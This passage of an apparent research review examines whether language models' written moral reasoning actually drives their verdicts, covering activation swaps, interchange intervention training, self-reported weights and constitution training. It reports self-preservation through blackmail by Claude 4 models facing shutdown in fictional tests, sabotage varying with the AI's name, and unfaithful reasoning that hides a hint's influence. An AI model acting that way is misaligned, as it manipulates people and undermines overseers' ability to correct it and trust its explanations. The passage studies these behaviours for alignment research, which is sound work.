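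Editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2 per cent of the time, and swapping states at layer 8 did so 76.9 per cent of the time. Copying the same states to a random position produced it only 11.3 per cent of the time, and swaps made after the network had answered never did. The text edit alone worked on 111 items, and the swap alone worked on 14. Written steps mattered less in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where swaps worked 68 per cent of the time on problems with two lookups and 30 per cent on problems with six.

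Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the written steps matter. Part of the gap between the edits and the swaps may instead come from incomplete swaps. A swap at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where the model can still use it when processing later words, and the method cuts off part of a name when the two names differ in length. Even so, the answer clearly depended on most of the written steps. Moral verdicts may depend less on written steps, since a network can often judge a short story about a promise without writing any.

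A model's answer can depend both on its stated reasoning and on something that reasoning leaves out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that networks trained to reason disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. In a moral case, the user's opinion could act as such a hint. If the reasoning never mentioned the opinion, editing the reasoning would not reveal its influence, but removing the opinion from the prompt would.

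### Moral reasons given before and after the decision

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) compares the reasons models give before a decision with those they give after it. In each of its 640 dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car can save only one of two groups. The groups contained one to five people and varied in age, gender, fitness and social status. Models from several companies gave their reasons first in one condition and their decision first in the other, usually with five samples per dilemma.

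Another network, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally. The researchers checked some of this sorting by hand and found good agreement. The table shows averages over all the networks.

| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share minus deontological share | 0.052 | 0.230 |
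| Preference for the larger group (0 = never saved, 1 = always saved) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

The gap of 0.230 means that about 62 per cent of the reasons given after a decision were consequentialist, compared with about 53 per cent of those given before it. Reasoning before the decision was, on average, almost evenly split between duties and consequences. It leaned towards duties in dilemmas about gender and towards consequences in dilemmas about age. The paper's abstract describes this reasoning as favouring duties, but that claim is less well supported than the shift between the two conditions.

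The networks that gave reasons first saved the larger group more often, even though they appealed to consequences less. Samway and colleagues also found that the types of reason a network gave before deciding correlated more strongly with its decisions than the types it gave afterwards. They take this as a sign that reasoning written before a decision is more faithful, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

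These results fit the graph in which the verdict causes the explanation, but the networks also made different decisions in the two conditions, which could account for the difference in their explanations. A researcher could test this by keeping the decision a network reached after reasoning, deleting the reasoning, and asking the network to explain the decision. If the new explanation still appealed to consequences more than the deleted reasoning did, the difference in decisions couldn't be the cause.

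*MoReBench* (2025) intervened on moral reasoning in 30 cases where human experts had written an argument for each of two possible actions. The researchers recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning, after an expert's argument for that choice, and after an expert's argument against it. They concluded that the content of the reasoning can materially influence the choice, and called written moral reasoning "moderately faithful". But a model that changes its choice after an expert's argument might still have reached its own verdict before it wrote any reasoning.

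Long deliberation isn't good evidence that the reasoning determines the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave networks the same moral dilemmas under several prompt formats. When the written reasoning contained self-checking under all three formats compared, the verdicts agreed across formats in 37.9 per cent of dilemmas. With no self-checking, they agreed in 76.2 per cent. The paper treats this as evidence that the deliberation of one network, QwQ-32B, is a performance. The gap could also arise because harder dilemmas cause both more self-checking and less stable verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) concludes more cautiously that moral justifications may be fluent without any causal connection to the outputs, so grading the justifications may not measure what researchers want to measure.

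### Self-reported decision weights

The most favourable evidence about self-reports comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as size and ceiling height. Each person weighted the five attributes by random numbers between −100 and 100. These weights never appeared in the training data, and because they were random, the models could not guess them from common sense about flats.

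The researchers then had each network make 50 new choices for every person and estimated its weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the network how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Next they trained it on accurate reports for half the people and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on 100 people whose preferences it had never learned, so its choices reflected its own assumptions.

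| Correlation between reported weights and weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original network, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New people, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New people, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

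The highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, and the trained networks come close to it. Before that training, the correlation was 0.54, so the reports accounted for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29). The improvement on new people is encouraging because it shows the networks learned more than a list of preferences.

But the study measured the "actual" weights from choices, so they are a rule extracted from behaviour. A network could report that rule accurately, and describe its choices correctly, even if it looked those choices up in a table. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the networks introspect. Fine-tuning on choices may have separately taught the networks to choose in a certain way and to describe that way of choosing.

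A swap could separate these possibilities in an open network. A researcher could train the network to choose flats for two people, one who likes high ceilings and one who dislikes them, and look for a site that encodes how much ceiling height matters to each person. If copying the value at that site from a run for one person into a run for the other changed both the choices and the reported weight, the report would depend on the variable that drives the choices. The same design would work for moral weights, such as how much an excuse counts against a broken promise.

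### Training a network to compute by a principle

Researchers can also try to make a principle true of a network. In Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, the method is interchange intervention training (IIT), which reverses distributed alignment search. The researcher fixes the site in advance, and training adjusts the network's weights, instead of a rotation, until the site behaves like the variable. For D, with base b and source s, the quantity to reduce is

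sum over all pairs of Loss(ℋ_D←s(b), ℒ_site←s(b)).

If this sum is zero over every pair of inputs, the high-level model, reduced to its inputs, D, and the verdict, is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two units. Read as part of the promise principle, the inputs are P, a broken promise, and N, the absence of a grave excuse. The units hold

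- h1 = 0.45P + 0.05N
- h2 = 0.05P + 0.5N,

and the network sets D to 1 if h1 + h2 is above 1. All four combinations of inputs give the right value of D. The first unit is supposed to carry P and the second N, but the network fails some swaps. Suppose the base agent keeps a harmless promise, so h2 is 0.5, and the source agent breaks a promise with an excuse, so h1 is 0.45. Copying h1 into the base gives a total of 0.95, and D stays at 0 when it should become 1. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an IIA of 81.25 per cent. A single training step raises the main weights and lowers the threshold, after which all 32 succeed. The network's ordinary outputs are the same as before.

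The method also works on larger networks. In one task, a handwritten digit indicates which of three other digits to report, and the test contains combinations that were missing from training. The network scored 0 per cent on the test after ordinary training, 94 per cent after IIT, and 91 per cent when it was given extra examples labelled by the causal model. In a language task, however, extra examples led to perfect answers but a very low IIA, while IIT reached nearly 100 per cent on both measures. Training a network to give a principle's verdicts, even on a wide range of cases, therefore doesn't guarantee that it will compute them by the principle's steps.

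*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies IIT outside language, to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. Applying IIT to the promise principle would require labelled stories of all eight kinds and access to the network's weights. Success would show that the retrained network uses D on stories like those, but the training wouldn't make the explanations accurate, because it adjusts only the verdicts.

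*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) extends IIT to explanations. A small language network turns a classifier's hidden state into a written explanation, and a copy of the classifier's final layers must recover the original answer from the small network's output, including after swaps. During training, though, the copy reads the small network's scores for all possible words, which contain far more information than the sentence a person sees. The scores could preserve everything about the classifier's decision even if the sentence gave the wrong reason.

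### Training on a written constitution

Developers usually train on text and graded answers instead of swaps. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. The network trains on synthetic documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings.
2. It trains on answers to questions where a rule applies, written by another network that has the constitution in front of it. The researchers keep only those whose answer and reasoning are both consistent with the constitution.
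3. It practises on similar questions, and a further network rewards answers that comply.

This procedure doesn't check which internal variables produce the answers. Its second step also trains the network to write reasoning that sounds like the constitution. The finished network may therefore cite a rule in its reasoning because it learned to write that way, which makes the citation weaker evidence that the rule drives its verdicts.

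Training of this kind can change behaviour in situations the constitution doesn't mention. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 networks sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, but its rate of misconduct across three kinds of test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

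A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, even though the AI in them faced no temptation of its own. In those examples, a user asks for advice about an ethical problem and the AI answers in line with the constitution. During preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

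These results come from a developer studying its own product. They are good evidence that the training text affects behaviour well beyond its own examples, but weaker evidence that the network applies the constitution's principles. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A principle against sabotage applies whatever the AI is called, so part of the good behaviour seems to depend on the network playing a particular character.

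Kutasov and colleagues also found that networks with better recall of the constitution did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. They conclude that the networks had partly internalised the text. But the networks had trained on different amounts of it, and more training could have improved both recall and behaviour without one causing the other. The networks also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so a researcher who relies on a network's self-description for its stated principle should use both wordings. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanisms behind several of their findings.

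Another approach is to train a network so that its stated rule and its behaviour agree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) asks a network to describe how it responds to a category of requests, has other networks judge whether its responses match that description, and rewards agreement. Training can change the description, the behaviour or both. Agreement also improved for categories and principles that weren't in the training set. This should make the network's statements more useful for predicting what it will do, but the reward measures only whether the rule fits the behaviour, in Quine's sense, and the fit can improve even if the rule doesn't guide the behaviour.

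To test whether training on a document makes a network compute by a principle, a researcher could train two copies of the same network on documents that match in length, tone and characters. In one set, a grave reason excuses a broken promise, and in the other it doesn't. If the first copy excuses such breaches in new stories and the second doesn't, the difference between the documents caused the difference in verdicts. The researcher would then search for D in both copies and in the original network. If a probe could already find D in the original, but swapping D changed verdicts only in the first copy, training would have made that copy's verdicts depend on a variable the network already had.
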